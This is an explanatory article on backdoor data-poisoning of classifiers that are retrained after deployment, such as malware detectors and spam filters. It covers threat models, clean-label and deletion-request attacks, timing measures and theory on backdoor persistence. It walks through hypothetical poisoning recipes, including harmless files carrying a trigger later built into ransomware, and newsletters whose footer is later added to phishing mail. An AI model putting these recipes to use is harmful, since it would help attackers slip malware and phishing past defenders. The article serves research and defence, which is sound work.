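# Backdoor attacks through the retraining data of deployed classifiers

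## How classifiers are retrained, and how poisoned data creates a backdoor

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. A malware detector sorts files into malicious and benign, a spam filter sorts email, and a network monitor separates attacks from ordinary traffic. In many of these systems, a training algorithm derives the sorting rule from a large collection of examples, each marked with its correct category, called a label.

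Companies that deploy classifiers usually retrain them repeatedly. They collect new examples after deployment, label them and train a new version, and some of the examples come from strangers. An attacker who plants suitable examples among them may teach the next version a hidden rule that assigns the attacker's chosen label to any input carrying a particular pattern. The rule is a backdoor, and the pattern is its trigger. The seriousness of the danger depends a good deal on what the attacker must know about the classifier.

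### Why classifiers need updates

Training a classifier assumes that future inputs will resemble past ones. In security, inputs change fairly quickly, a problem known as concept drift. Malware authors add functions, disguise their code and adapt it to new environments, and *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) identifies these changes as the main source of drift. Some changes are a direct response to detectors. *Trident* (2026) describes how malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public scanning services such as VirusTotal and keep modifying the code until no scanner flags it.

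In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) arranged Android malware from 2005 to 2020 into batches by date and compared models trained only on the earliest batch with models retrained on every batch. Even the worst type of model with retraining averaged 93.3% accuracy, compared with 84.2% for the best type without it. This gap probably overstates the benefit of retraining, because the task was to tell one malware family from another, each model had only 60 training files, and the researchers tuned their models on the test data. A commercial detector trained on millions of files would presumably lose accuracy more slowly. Still, models clearly lose accuracy without retraining, and this also happens with images. In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022)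 rotated handwritten digits a little further at each of 15 steps, and a model without updates fell from 99% accuracy to 46%.

Most companies retrain on a fixed schedule, which Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, calls the de facto industrial standard. In simulations that included real network-intrusion records, with the model frozen between retrainings, a fixed schedule beat policies that waited for an alarm when the drift was abrupt or gradual, by as much as 27 percentage points on the intrusion data. The alarm-driven policies did better only when old conditions kept coming back. A fixed schedule also lets an outsider guess when the company is gathering data for the next version, a risk the simulations did not test.

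### One update from collection to release

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how a security company typically builds a malware detector. The company uses the same process to update it.

Retraining starts with the company acquiring files in bulk from threat-intelligence platforms, where anyone, including an attacker, can submit a file. The company uses these platforms because it needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, and because harmless software is so varied (custom programs, old versions, the output of different compilers) that no company could gather a representative sample alone.

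The platform then labels each file by running it through a pool of existing antivirus engines and deriving a label from their verdicts. Other systems rely on human experts for labelling. The most common remedy for drift in malware detection, according to *Trident*, is to have experts periodically label a selection of new samples, add those to the training set and retrain.

The company can then filter the incoming files and combine them with a smaller set that it has vetted itself. Severi and colleagues think thorough screening is very hard at this scale because the volume is enormous and the work requires specialised staff and tools.

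To train a classifier, software first converts each file into a list of measured quantities, such as its size or the number of sections it contains. The set of these quantities is called the feature space. In EMBER, a public collection of Windows files that researchers often use, the list has 2,351 entries. The training algorithm then fits a model to the lists and their labels. Before release, the company tests the model on labelled files that it held back from training. It checks overall accuracy and pays particular attention to false alarms, which are expensive for a security vendor. The old version keeps serving customers in the meantime. Dasari cites industrial reports that the new model takes over hours to days after retraining starts.

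The attacker considered here can interfere with only the first step. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023) uses the term data-only for an attacker who can tamper with training examples but with no other part of the training process. In *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) treat collection and labelling as separate steps, and distinguish attackers who can corrupt both from attackers who can only contribute samples. Attacks of the second kind are called clean-label attacks, because the poisoned examples carry whatever label the normal process gave them. Someone who uploads a file to a scanning platform is normally limited to this kind of attack, because they don't control how the antivirus engines classify the file.

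Operators of industrial plants also often retrain their intrusion detectors on data from the running plant, to keep up with slow shifts in the sensor signals. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes this practice in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. An attacker who can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors while the operator is collecting that data influences the next detector.

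### Three ways of making the next version

Li and colleagues write the version that follows the *i*-th update as

$$F_i = g(D_0, \dots, D_i;\ F_0, \dots, F_{i-1}),$$

where each $D$ is one batch of data, each $F$ is one version of the model and $g$ is any training procedure. The formula is deliberately loose, and companies fill it in differently.

Retraining from scratch discards the earlier models and fits a new one, usually to all the data gathered so far. Fine-tuning keeps the current model, $F_{i-1}$, and trains it further on the new batch, $D_i$. Fine-tuning is attractive because it is faster. Li and colleagues cite about an hour to fine-tune AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, against more than six days to train it from scratch. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) allows for both methods in the retraining decision, and either one counts as an update here.

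In online learning, the deployed model changes slightly after every labelled example instead of being retrained in separate rounds. In Dasari's simulations, this kept a simple linear model so up to date that full retraining made no practically significant difference in any of 54 comparisons. However, the simulations supplied the true label immediately after each prediction, and a malware detector seldom gets labels that quickly. Online learning also leaves no obvious time to test a new version before customers depend on it.

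### What makes a model backdoored

In a hypothetical attack, an attacker writes 1,000 small, harmless programs, such as unit converters, and gives them all a 1999 compilation date and two empty sections of an unusual size. The attacker uploads them to a scanning platform, where antivirus engines correctly label them benign, and a security company includes them in the training data for its next update. Every file in the new training set with this odd combination of features is labeled benign. Some weeks after the release, the attacker builds the same date and empty sections into ransomware.

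The attack works if two conditions hold. Let $F$ be the model that the company would have obtained from clean data and $F_b$ the one it obtained from poisoned data. The two models should agree on ordinary inputs $x$, so $F_b(x) = F(x)$. The poisoned model should give the attacker's label to inputs $x_t$ that carry the trigger, so $F_b(x_t) = y_t$. Severi and colleagues also require that the clean model classify the triggered inputs correctly. Without that requirement, the empty sections might fool any detector, even if the poisoning contributed nothing. In practice the equalities hold only approximately, so researchers require a high success rate on triggered inputs and little change on the rest.

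Ordinary training can produce such a model. The algorithm adjusts the model to reduce its total error over all the examples, and it cannot distinguish the attacker's examples from the others. If the attacker controls labels, they can add malicious files that contain the trigger and are labeled "benign". These labels conflict with the rest of the data, so the easiest way to fit a group of such files is to rely on the trigger. A clean-label attack is less direct, because the harmless programs in the example already look benign and the model could classify them correctly while ignoring the date and the empty sections. The attack works only if the trigger is easy to learn as evidence that a file is benign, and if that evidence is strong enough to outweigh the signs of malice in a later file. This is presumably why clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples, as NIST observes.

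In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that a trigger cannot be distinguished from any other feature a model learns without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto photographs of cats in a training set without changing the labels. The resulting model was more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. They also found that a tennis ball works as a trigger in ImageNet, a standard image collection, without any tampering.

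The idea of a backdoor in a neural network goes back to Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), who in *BadNets* trained a traffic-sign detector that misclassified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when a small sticker was present. Their attacker was the outside firm that trained the model, which could change any part of the training, not only the data. Later that year, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* that changing the data alone was enough. About 50 poisoned images, with labels chosen by the attacker, among roughly 600,000 gave a face-recognition model a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time.

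### Attacks that resemble a backdoor

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the trained detector unchanged and alters a malicious file until the detector misses it. A backdoor takes more effort at the start, but afterwards the same trigger can work for many different pieces of malware. It also requires the attacker to alter both the training data and the inputs to the released model, and NIST knows of no other class of attack that requires both.

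Other poisoning attacks have different aims. In an availability attack, the attacker tries to make the classifier useless to everyone. An early example against spam filters used spam messages stuffed with words from legitimate email. After training on them, the filter began to block real correspondence. Targeted poisoning is meant to change the verdict on one input, or a handful, that the attacker picked in advance. In the invented case, getting a single known file to pass would be targeted poisoning, whereas the backdoor is meant to work for files that the attacker has not written yet.

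Availability attacks usually show up in routine performance figures because they lower them. A backdoor does not, because it leaves accuracy on ordinary files almost unchanged. Suppose the company tests each version of the classifier on 20,000 held-back files. The old version classified 19,800 correctly and the new one classifies 19,790. Accuracy has fallen from 99% to 98.95%, which nobody would investigate. The test could reveal the backdoor only if the test set included malicious files with the trigger, and no such files are in circulation before the attacker releases the ransomware.

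Testing does not reveal the backdoor even if the trigger gets into the test set by accident. If a company splits its new files at random into training and test sets, some of the attacker's unit converters will probably end up in the test set. These files carry the trigger and are labeled "benign", so when the backdoored model classifies them as benign, the test counts each result as correct.

### Measuring an attack

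Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the poisoned model classifies correctly, 98.95% in the example. The attack success rate is calculated on triggered inputs that a clean model classifies correctly. It is the share of those inputs to which the poisoned model gives the attacker's label. If the classifier detected all of 1,000 triggered malicious files before the update and detects 30 of them after it, the success rate is 970 out of 1,000, or 97%.

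When comparing publications, it matters whether the success rate is computed only over files that a clean model catches. Guo and colleagues compute it over all triggered test inputs from outside the target class. Suppose the test included 200 triggered malicious files that the clean detector missed, in addition to the 1,000 it caught. An attack that had no effect would then score 200 out of 1,200, about 17%, by their formula, but zero if only the 1,000 caught files were counted.

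The invented figures are plausible. In one of Severi and colleagues' experiments on EMBER, the attacker had full access to the model. With 6,000 poisoned files in a training set of 600,000, detection of triggered malware fell from 100% to below 3% on average, while clean accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Those 6,000 files correspond to a poisoning rate of 1%, meaning that the attacker inserted or altered 1% of the training examples. When a classifier is updated repeatedly, the rate depends on how the company updates it as well as on how many files the attacker poisons. Suppose the company's new batch holds 100,000 files, of which 1,000 are the attacker's. If the company fine-tunes on the new batch alone, the poisoning rate is 1%. If it retrains from scratch on the new batch plus the 500,000 older files it has kept, the same 1,000 files make up about 0.17%. To reach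 1% of the combined set through that one batch, the attacker would have to supply 6,000 of its 100,000 files, which would be much easier to notice.

Guo and colleagues also define the poisoning rate within a single class, which is often more informative for a clean-label attack because all the poisoned files are labeled benign. With equal numbers of malicious and benign files, the attacker's share of the benign examples is 2% in the new batch and 0.33% in the cumulative set. These rates alone do not show which form of update is safer, because fine-tuning starts from weights learned from older, clean data, and poisoning 1% of the data in a short round of further training may have less effect than poisoning 1% in a full round.

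## Describing what the attacker can change and what the attacker knows

A threat model describes what an attacker can change and what the attacker knows. Without one, an attack's success rate means little, because two attackers with the same poisoning rate can have very different access and knowledge. For example, one may have uploaded a thousand files to a public scanning platform without ever seeing the detector, while the other works for the company that runs the detector and has read its source code.

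### What a data-only attacker controls

In the data-only threat model, the attacker can add or alter some of the company's training examples, or get some removed, but can change nothing else. The company runs its own training code with its own settings, and nobody tampers afterwards with the weights (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts) or the software that serves the model to customers. Li and colleagues apply this restriction to the initial training and to every later update.

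NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists six capabilities that describe the same position. Four are control over training data, the model's parameters, the inputs to the deployed model, and the source code of the learning algorithm. Another is query access, which lets the attacker submit inputs to the model and see its outputs. The remaining one, label limit, is actually a restriction, and it marks clean-label attacks. A data-only backdoor attacker controls training data and later inputs but not the model or the source code, and does not need query access.

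Several kinds of people could hold this position, most obviously outside contributors. They could add data through the scanning platforms described earlier, or through crowdsourcing applications that reward users for adding their own data to a shared collection, an example from *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2023). Guo and colleagues point out that an attacker can also leave poisoned material on the internet and wait for the company to collect it.

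A firm that sells labelled email or malware may be able to control the labels as well as the files, because its customers may accept both. An insider, such as an analyst who checks labels, may be able to edit the training data without access to the training code. The insider probably knows which features the classifier uses and when the company will next retrain it. If the insider can also edit the training code, the attack is no longer data-only.

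A description of an attacker has to state control and knowledge separately, because attackers who can change only the training data may differ greatly in what they know. Guo and colleagues allow for such an attacker to know the model's architecture, training settings and loss function (the measure of error that training minimises). The attacker in Li and colleagues' study can change the same things but doesn't know the architecture, weights or settings.

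### Pretrained models, labels and deletion requests

Many companies start from a model that someone else has trained and fine-tune it on their own data. If an attacker has written a backdoor directly into that model's weights, the attack is not data-only, however often the company retrains afterwards. Vassilev and colleagues classify this attack separately, as supply-chain model poisoning. The attack in *BadNets*, where the attacker is an outside firm that trained the model for its client, is not data-only either.

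The case is harder to classify if the supplier is honest and the attacker has only planted examples in the supplier's training data. The company that downloads the model never handles the poisoned examples, so it can't screen them, and its situation is much like having downloaded tampered weights. It seems best to call this a data-only attack on the supplier's model and to keep it separate from attacks through the company's own retraining data. The latter do include a backdoor that entered through one of the company's earlier batches and has survived in the weights it is now fine-tuning.

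Labels are part of the training data, so an attacker who can choose them is still data-only, as is an attacker limited to clean-label attacks.

A clean-label attacker can still influence the label by starting with a harmless program and altering it slightly. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, did this with Android apps that VirusTotal classified as benign, and 89% of the altered versions still passed as benign. An attacker who chooses labels outright risks detection, because a file with an obviously wrong label is easy to spot. Guo and colleagues think such attacks are likely to fail if the company inspects its training data.

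Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR let people demand the deletion of their data. Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular records from a trained model. The simplest method is to retrain from scratch on the remaining data, which makes each deletion a small update to the training data.

Zhang and colleagues showed how an attacker can use deletion requests to activate a backdoor. The attacker contributes poisoned examples, which carry the trigger and the attacker's chosen label, and "mitigation" examples, which carry the trigger and the correct label. The mitigation examples counteract the poison, so the first version of the model behaves normally. The attacker then asks the company to delete the mitigation examples a few at a time, and the backdoor gradually appears.

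When the trigger was a visible patch, the attack needed poisoned examples equal to at most 1% of the original training set and mitigation examples equal to at most 2%. If the original set holds 100,000 examples and the attacker adds 1,000 poisoned and 2,000 mitigation examples, the attacker's share of the training data is about 2.9% while the backdoor is dormant and, contrary to what one would expect, only about 1% once it is active.

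Whether this counts as data-only depends on whose records the attacker can delete. The attacker in *ReVeil* (2025) can access only their own data and request its deletion, like any legitimate user. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, set stricter limits by requiring the attacker's examples to keep their original labels and allowing deletion requests only for records that the attacker submitted and the company used. They object that an earlier clean-label attack had the attacker delete other records, which they say is not how a realistic deletion service works.

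With that restriction, the attack is within the boundary, because the attacker changes only the set of examples and the company's own software updates the model. This is true even if the company uses a faster unlearning method that adjusts the weights without full retraining. NIST's definition of training data control covers only inserting and modifying examples, so it needs a slight extension to include removing them.

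### The four dimensions of FAIL

Suciu and colleagues proposed the FAIL model as a way of describing attackers in more detail. The letters stand for features, algorithm, instances and leverage. The first three concern knowledge, and leverage concerns control. If software converts each input into a list of features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, the attacker's position in the feature space consists of two sets:

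$$R = \{x_i : x_i \text{ is readable}\}, \qquad W = \{x_i : x_i \text{ is writable}\}.$$

$R$ contains the features the attacker knows about, and $W$ those the attacker can change.

The features an attacker knows about need not be the same as those the attacker can change. A commercial malware detector may combine features that an outsider could guess, such as the system calls a program makes, with undisclosed ones, such as a reputation score. An attacker may also know that a feature exists without knowing its exact value. Attackers can sometimes change a feature they don't know about. If a file's reputation score rises as more machines download it, an attacker who arranges many downloads will raise the score even without knowing it exists.

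The algorithm dimension covers what the attacker knows about how the company trains its model. The attacker may know the general type of model, such as a neural network or a collection of decision trees, without knowing the training settings or the final weights. Suciu and colleagues write $A'$ for the algorithm the attacker uses to prepare the poison, which may differ from the company's algorithm $A$.

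Instances, written $S'$, are the labelled examples available to the attacker. If a company trains on public data, the attacker can collect the same data. A malware-detection company's collection is largely private, so an outsider may have to gather a substitute.

Together these determine the quality of the attacker's surrogate model. The company's clean model is $h^* = A(S^*)$, where $S^*$ is its training set without the poison. The attacker can only compute $h' = A'(S')$, using the features in $R$, and has to test the poison on $h'$. The test may mislead where the two models differ. For instance, if the attacker's collection contains hardly any installers, a few poisoned installers may change the surrogate a lot but would have much less effect on a company model trained on thousands of ordinary ones.

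Leverage is the part of an input's features that the attacker can change. Suciu and colleagues illustrate it with a system that predicts which software vulnerabilities attackers will exploit, using Twitter posts and public vulnerability databases. Anyone can post tweets about a vulnerability, but the attacker can't edit its database entry or add a new vulnerability to the training set. Changing one feature may also change others, since tweets that raise the frequency of a chosen word also raise the total number of tweets. The features the attacker can't change can cancel out the altered ones, so an attacker with little leverage typically needs more poisoned examples.

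FAIL was built around evasion and targeted poisoning, and for a backdoor it helps to specify leverage twice. In their analysis of *BadNets*, Suciu and colleagues note that the attacker had full leverage over the training images but could change only certain regions of an image at test time. Let $W_{\text{train}}$ be the features that the attacker can set in the poisoned examples and $W_{\text{test}}$ those that the attacker can set in later inputs. The trigger has to use features that belong to both:

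$$\text{trigger features} \subseteq W_{\text{train}} \cap W_{\text{test}}.$$

The 1999 compilation date in the earlier example qualifies, because the attacker can put it into both a unit converter and ransomware. A well-known software firm's digital signature would not qualify, because an attacker could upload genuine programs that carry it but couldn't sign the ransomware with it.

Researchers can vary these dimensions one at a time. Suciu and colleagues did this for targeted poisoning of an Android malware detector, and hiding features from the attacker and limiting which ones the attacker could modify appeared to hamper the attacker most.

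### Why "black box" is ambiguous

Most publications describe the attacker's knowledge less precisely, using terms such as "white-box" and "black-box". Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the system, including the training data, architecture and training settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query it. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, and researchers study that case mainly to see how a system performs against the strongest possible attacker.

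Grey-box covers everything in between, and NIST's taxonomy refers readers to FAIL for these cases. A grey-box attacker might know the architecture but not the weights. Another might know the feature space and have data from the same distribution as the training set. This common assumption matters a good deal in fields such as security and finance, where software extracts features before training.

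Suciu and colleagues use two evasion studies to show that the term "black box" can cover attackers with very different knowledge. The black-box attacker of Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) knows every feature of the input, while that of Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) has only the raw data, not the features extracted from it. The difference may be small for photographs, whose features are often just the pixels, but it is large for malware. An attacker who knows the whole EMBER feature list can look for rare combinations of values, while one who has only the files must guess what the detector measures. Suciu and colleagues add that security companies often rely on keeping features secret and worry less about hiding the algorithm, so a study that withholds only the algorithm from the attacker may leave out the main obstacle.

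Zhang and colleagues use "black-box" in yet another way, for an attacker who does not know the architecture or parameters and cannot access or modify the training process. This definition mixes knowledge with control. A data-only attacker cannot modify the training process, even with a complete description of the model.

### Knowledge of a version that does not exist yet

These descriptions all treat the target as a single model. But a deployed classifier has a current version, which the attacker may be able to study, and a next version, which the attacker wants to corrupt. An attacker who prepares poison while the company is collecting batch $D_i$ may know a lot about $F_{i-1}$. Nobody, including the company, can have white-box knowledge of $F_i$ at that point, because it does not exist yet and $D_i$ will include files that other people have not written.

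The attacker can at best know some of what determines the next version of the classifier. The feature space probably changes slowly, because a company that changes it has to reprocess all its stored files. The architecture may also stay the same for many updates. The usefulness of the old training data and the current weights depends on how the company updates the classifier. If it retrains from scratch on everything it has stored, an attacker with a copy of the old data has most of the next version's training data. If it fine-tunes on the new batch alone, the current weights are likely to be more useful than the old data, because training starts from them.

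Even an attacker with complete knowledge of a classifier cannot always predict the outcome of an attack. In one of Suciu and colleagues' experiments, the attacker knew everything about an image classifier but still could not predict exactly which attacks would succeed, because the training software introduced random variation.

Similarly, an attacker cannot use queries to the current detector to find out whether the poison will work, and has to wait for the release of the retrained detector. Queries are still useful for confirming that the current detector catches a triggered file, because poisoning is unnecessary if the trigger already fools it.

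In laboratory work, researchers who train a model only once can easily overlook the timing of an attack. They can give a white-box attacker the entire clean training set, including examples that a real company would not yet have collected when the attacker had to act. The resulting success rate is best read as an upper estimate of how much knowledge can help an attacker. Real attackers seem to have managed with less knowledge. In the poisoning incidents that Vassilev and colleagues describe, attackers made their poison after an initial release and counted on the developers to keep updating the model.

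### When the poisoning happens

Li and colleagues distinguish attackers by how often they can poison the data. In one-shot poisoning, the attacker can do so only once, either before the initial training or during one later update. In repeated poisoning, which they call continuous, the attacker also poisons the data for subsequent updates. The repeated attacker is more powerful, partly because they can test the trigger on each release and improve the next set of examples, but each new batch also gives the company another chance to notice.

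After one-shot poisoning, the company may still train on the poison more than once. If it retrains from scratch on all its stored data, it uses the same poisoned files to train every later version until someone removes them, but it uses them in only one update if it fine-tunes on each new batch alone.

Threat models usually limit the number of examples an attacker can poison. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, argue that this limit often has no basis in practice, because one person can pose as many users or keep posting material online. Time is harder to manipulate, so they assign each example a birth date, the time when it becomes available for collection, and assume that the attacker cannot set this date directly. The attacker can still choose when to upload a file, and may be able to block someone else's upload and submit the same file later, but can't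 backdate a file to before the attack began.

Let $t_{\text{end}}$ be the time when data collection ends, and let $D_{\text{poison}}$ be the set of all examples that the attacker inserted or removed, each with its birth date $t$. Then

$$\text{earliness} = t_{\text{end}} - \min_{D_{\text{poison}}} t + 1,$$

$$\text{duration} = \max_{D_{\text{poison}}} t - \min_{D_{\text{poison}}} t + 1.$$

Earliness measures how long before the end of collection the attack began, and duration measures how long it lasted. Suppose collection ends in month 12 and the poisoned examples date from months 5 to 7. Earliness is $12 - 5 + 1 = 8$ months, and duration is $7 - 5 + 1 = 3$ months. Adding 1 includes the first month in the count.

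Earliness and duration don't depend on the number of poisoned examples or on gaps between uploads. An attack that uploads files in months 5 and 7 but not in month 6 still has a duration of 3. If the company keeps the files and trains another version on data collected up to month 18, the earliness of the same attack rises to 14 while its duration stays at 3. Wang and Feizi limit the attacker by these two measures instead of by the number of poisoned examples, and design a defence, temporal aggregation, around them.

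How early the attacker acts also affects what they can know. An attacker who stops in month 7 has to prepare the poison without seeing anything the company collects in the next five months. One who waits until month 12 may be able to see much of that material, at least where it comes from public sources, but has little time left to get the poison into the collection.

The formulas do not fully capture deletion attacks. Suppose an attacker uploads poisoned and mitigation examples in months 5 to 7, then asks the company in month 11 to delete the mitigation examples. After the deletion, the mitigation examples are not in the training set, and they would not have been there without the attacker either, so they count as neither inserted nor removed. The calculated duration is still 3 months, although the attacker's actions span 7.

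### A spam-filter attacker described in full

Suppose an email provider fine-tunes its spam filter every 13 weeks on a million recent messages, which its own staff and rules label as spam or legitimate. An attacker opens 50 mailboxes with the provider. In weeks 9 to 11, the attacker sends them a total of 2,000 harmless gardening newsletters, each with the same oddly worded footer. The provider labels the newsletters legitimate and includes them in the next update, where they make up 0.2% of the examples. After the provider releases the updated filter, the attacker adds the footer to phishing messages.

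| What to specify | The spam-filter attacker | Closest term in NIST's taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Adds 2,000 newsletters and cannot alter or remove other people's mail | Training data control |
| Labels | Cannot choose them, but expects "legitimate" | Label limit |
| Later inputs | Sends phishing messages with the footer | Testing data control |
| Weights and training code | No access | No model control or source code control |
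| Queries | Sends test messages and sees which folder they reach | Query access |
| Features known | Word counts and some header fields, but not the sender's reputation score | Attacker knowledge |
| Algorithm known | None, so guesses a simple linear model | Attacker knowledge |
| Instances known | A public email collection and the contents of the 50 mailboxes | Attacker knowledge |
| Leverage in training | Wording, layout and the headers that the sender writes | Part of training data control |
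| Leverage after release | The same, but the message must keep its phishing link | Part of testing data control |
| Version known | Can query the current filter and knows only the likely release date of the next | None |
| Repetition | One-shot | None |
| Earliness and duration | $13 - 9 + 1 = 5$ weeks and $11 - 9 + 1 = 3$ weeks | None |

Researchers could reasonably disagree about whether this attacker is black-box or grey-box. The algorithm and the private training data point to black-box, while the attacker's partial knowledge of the features suggests grey-box. The last three rows of the table have no counterpart in Vassilev and colleagues' scheme because it classifies attacks by learning stage, goal, capability and knowledge. The scheme separates training from deployment, but it does not record which version of the classifier the attacker has studied or how long before the update the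 poisoning began.

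## What mathematical results say about poisoned updates

An attacker who poisons a single batch needs the backdoor to outlast later updates. Li and colleagues proved that, for one well-behaved kind of model, the backdoor can't survive enough fine-tuning on clean data, which brings the model back to roughly where it would have been without the poison.

### Fine-tuning on clean data

Li and colleagues assume that the training loss, plotted against the model's weights $\theta$, is strongly convex. This means it is shaped like a bowl that curves upwards at some minimum rate in every direction, so it has exactly one lowest point. They also assume that the loss is smooth, meaning its slope changes only at a limited rate.

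Let $L_0$ be the loss on clean data, with its lowest point at $\theta_0^*$. Let $L_p$ be the poison loss, which is low when the model gives triggered inputs the attacker's label. At a poisoning rate of $\rho$, the initial training minimises $\rho L_p + (1-\rho)L_0$ and ends at $\theta_{\text{mix}}$. Lemma 4.2 limits how far the poison has moved the model:

$$\|\theta_{\text{mix}} - \theta_0^*\| \le \frac{\rho\,\|\nabla L_p(\theta_0^*)\|}{\rho\sigma_p + (1-\rho)\sigma_b}.$$

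The constants $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_b$ are the minimum curvatures of the poison loss and the clean loss, and $\nabla L_p(\theta_0^*)$ is the gradient of the poison loss at the clean optimum. At $\theta_{\text{mix}}$, the contributions of the poison and the clean data to the gradient cancel out. The more sharply the combined loss curves, the closer $\theta_{\text{mix}}$ is to the clean optimum. The bound is zero without poison and rises with $\rho$.

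Theorem 4.3 is about what happens when the company fine-tunes this model on clean data by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps. If step $t$ has size $1/(\sigma_b t)$, the model comes within a distance $\epsilon$ of the clean optimum after

$$T = \frac{\rho\,\gamma_p}{\epsilon\,(\rho\sigma_p + (1-\rho)\sigma_b)}$$

steps, where $\gamma_p$ is the smoothness constant of the poison loss. With both convexity constants equal to 1, smoothness 10 and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the formula reduces to $1{,}000\rho$. That makes 100 steps at a 10% poisoning rate and 10 steps at 1%.

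These numbers show little beyond the scaling, because the example does not meet one of the proof's assumptions. The proof assumes that the poisoned model starts farther than $(\gamma_b/\sigma_b)^2$ from the clean optimum, where $\gamma_b$ is the smoothness constant of the clean loss. That threshold is at least 1, but the starting distance in the example is at most 1 at the higher poisoning rate and 0.1 at the lower one. Without the assumption, an earlier line of the proof guarantees recovery only after 100 or more steps at either poisoning rate.

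The theorem also leaves out drift, since the fine-tuning data come from the original distribution, and it measures distance between weights rather than attack success rate. The formula has no term for the attacker's knowledge, so for given constants the step count is the same for every attacker, though a well-informed one might find a trigger with less favourable constants.

The assumption of a single lowest point does not hold for neural networks. Two sets of weights can do equally well on clean data although only one contains the backdoor. Clean fine-tuning changes the weights only to reduce errors on clean inputs, so it changes little in a backdoored network that already makes hardly any. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) traced the clean loss and the backdoor loss during fine-tuning for four attacks. Even with all the available clean samples, the networks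 often stayed trapped in a region where the backdoor still worked. In Li and colleagues' own experiments with networks, the backdoors did fade, but beyond a certain poisoning rate more poison made them fade sooner, which contradicts the theorem.

### Room for a second rule

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) shows exactly when a model can contain a backdoor. It uses a measure called memorization capacity, which applies to a family of classifiers, such as all linear ones. Memorization capacity is the largest number of separate sets of unusual inputs to which the family can assign any labels while still agreeing with the true rule on ordinary inputs with probability 1.

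Suppose one feature is zero in every ordinary file. A linear classifier's weight for this feature has no effect on ordinary files, so no one can tell from clean data alone whether the weight is wrong. An attacker who sets the feature to 1 in malicious files and labels them benign can therefore control the weight. More generally, if a classifier uses $d$ features but ordinary data occupy only $s$ dimensions, the capacity is at least $d - s$, and an attacker could plant that many different backdoors at once. With 2,351 features and data that vary in 2,000 independent ways, the capacity would be at least 351.

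At the other extreme, Manoj and Blum consider linear classifiers whose boundary passes through a solid convex region that ordinary inputs fill. These classifiers have zero capacity, because any tilt of the boundary misclassifies some ordinary inputs.

They proved that a backdoor of their kind is possible if the capacity, counted over the inputs that the attacker's triggers can produce, is at least 1, and impossible if it is zero. When it is possible, the number of poisoned examples that suffices is of the order of

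$$m \sim \frac{1}{\epsilon_{\text{adv}}}\left(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal H) + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{adv}}$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, $\delta$ is the chance that the whole attack fails, and $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal H)$ is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible the family is. The formula omits a constant factor, so an attacker can't use it to calculate how many files to upload.

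In this model, the number of poisoned files an attacker needs does not depend on the number of clean ones, so enough poisoned files will work even if they are a tiny share of the total. If a company retrains from scratch on everything it has stored, each new batch of clean files lowers the poisoning rate but never removes the backdoor. Fine-tuning does remove it in Li and colleagues' theorem, partly because the poisoned files are no longer in the training data. The other reason is that the theorem assumes the clean loss is strongly convex, so every move away from the clean optimum increases that loss.

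The proof assumes that the company's training always finds a classifier with no errors on the training set, including the poisoned examples. It also assumes that the attacker chooses the labels, so it does not cover clean-label attacks. A more careful company could sometimes notice the attack because training would fail to fit the data. Manoj and Blum show that no classifier perfectly fits a sufficiently poisoned training set if training limits the size of the weights and requires every example to lie a certain distance from the decision boundary, and the trigger is smaller than that distance.

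### Which triggers work best

Capacity determines whether a backdoor is possible, but an attacker also has to choose a trigger. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, analysed triggers that shift an input by a fixed vector $\eta$. The attacker shifts a random share $\rho$ of the training inputs and gives them all the target label. If absolute error is the measure of loss, their upper bounds simplify to

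$$r_{\text{clean}} \le \frac{r_{\text{poi}} + h}{1-\rho}, \qquad r_{\text{trig}} \le \frac{r_{\text{poi}} + h}{\rho}.$$

The left-hand sides are the poisoned model's expected errors on clean and triggered inputs, where an error on a triggered input means a failure of the backdoor. $r_{\text{poi}}$ is its error on new data with the same mixture of clean and poisoned examples as the training set. The term $h$ is the probability that an ordinary input lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from the average of its class, measured along the trigger's direction. (The class with the higher probability counts, and the trigger must not point too closely along the line between the two averages.)

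If $r_{\text{poi}} + h$ is 0.001 and the poisoning rate is 1%, the error is at most about 0.001 on clean inputs but could be as high as 0.1 on triggered ones. A low poisoning rate therefore helps preserve the model's accuracy on clean inputs but makes the backdoor less certain to work.

The term $h$ is small when the trigger moves inputs to where ordinary inputs rarely occur, so that only the poison determines the label there. A trigger of a given length therefore works best in the direction in which ordinary data vary least. Wang and colleagues proved this for data with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and checked it in a small simulation, where the backdoor failed least often when the trigger pointed in that direction.

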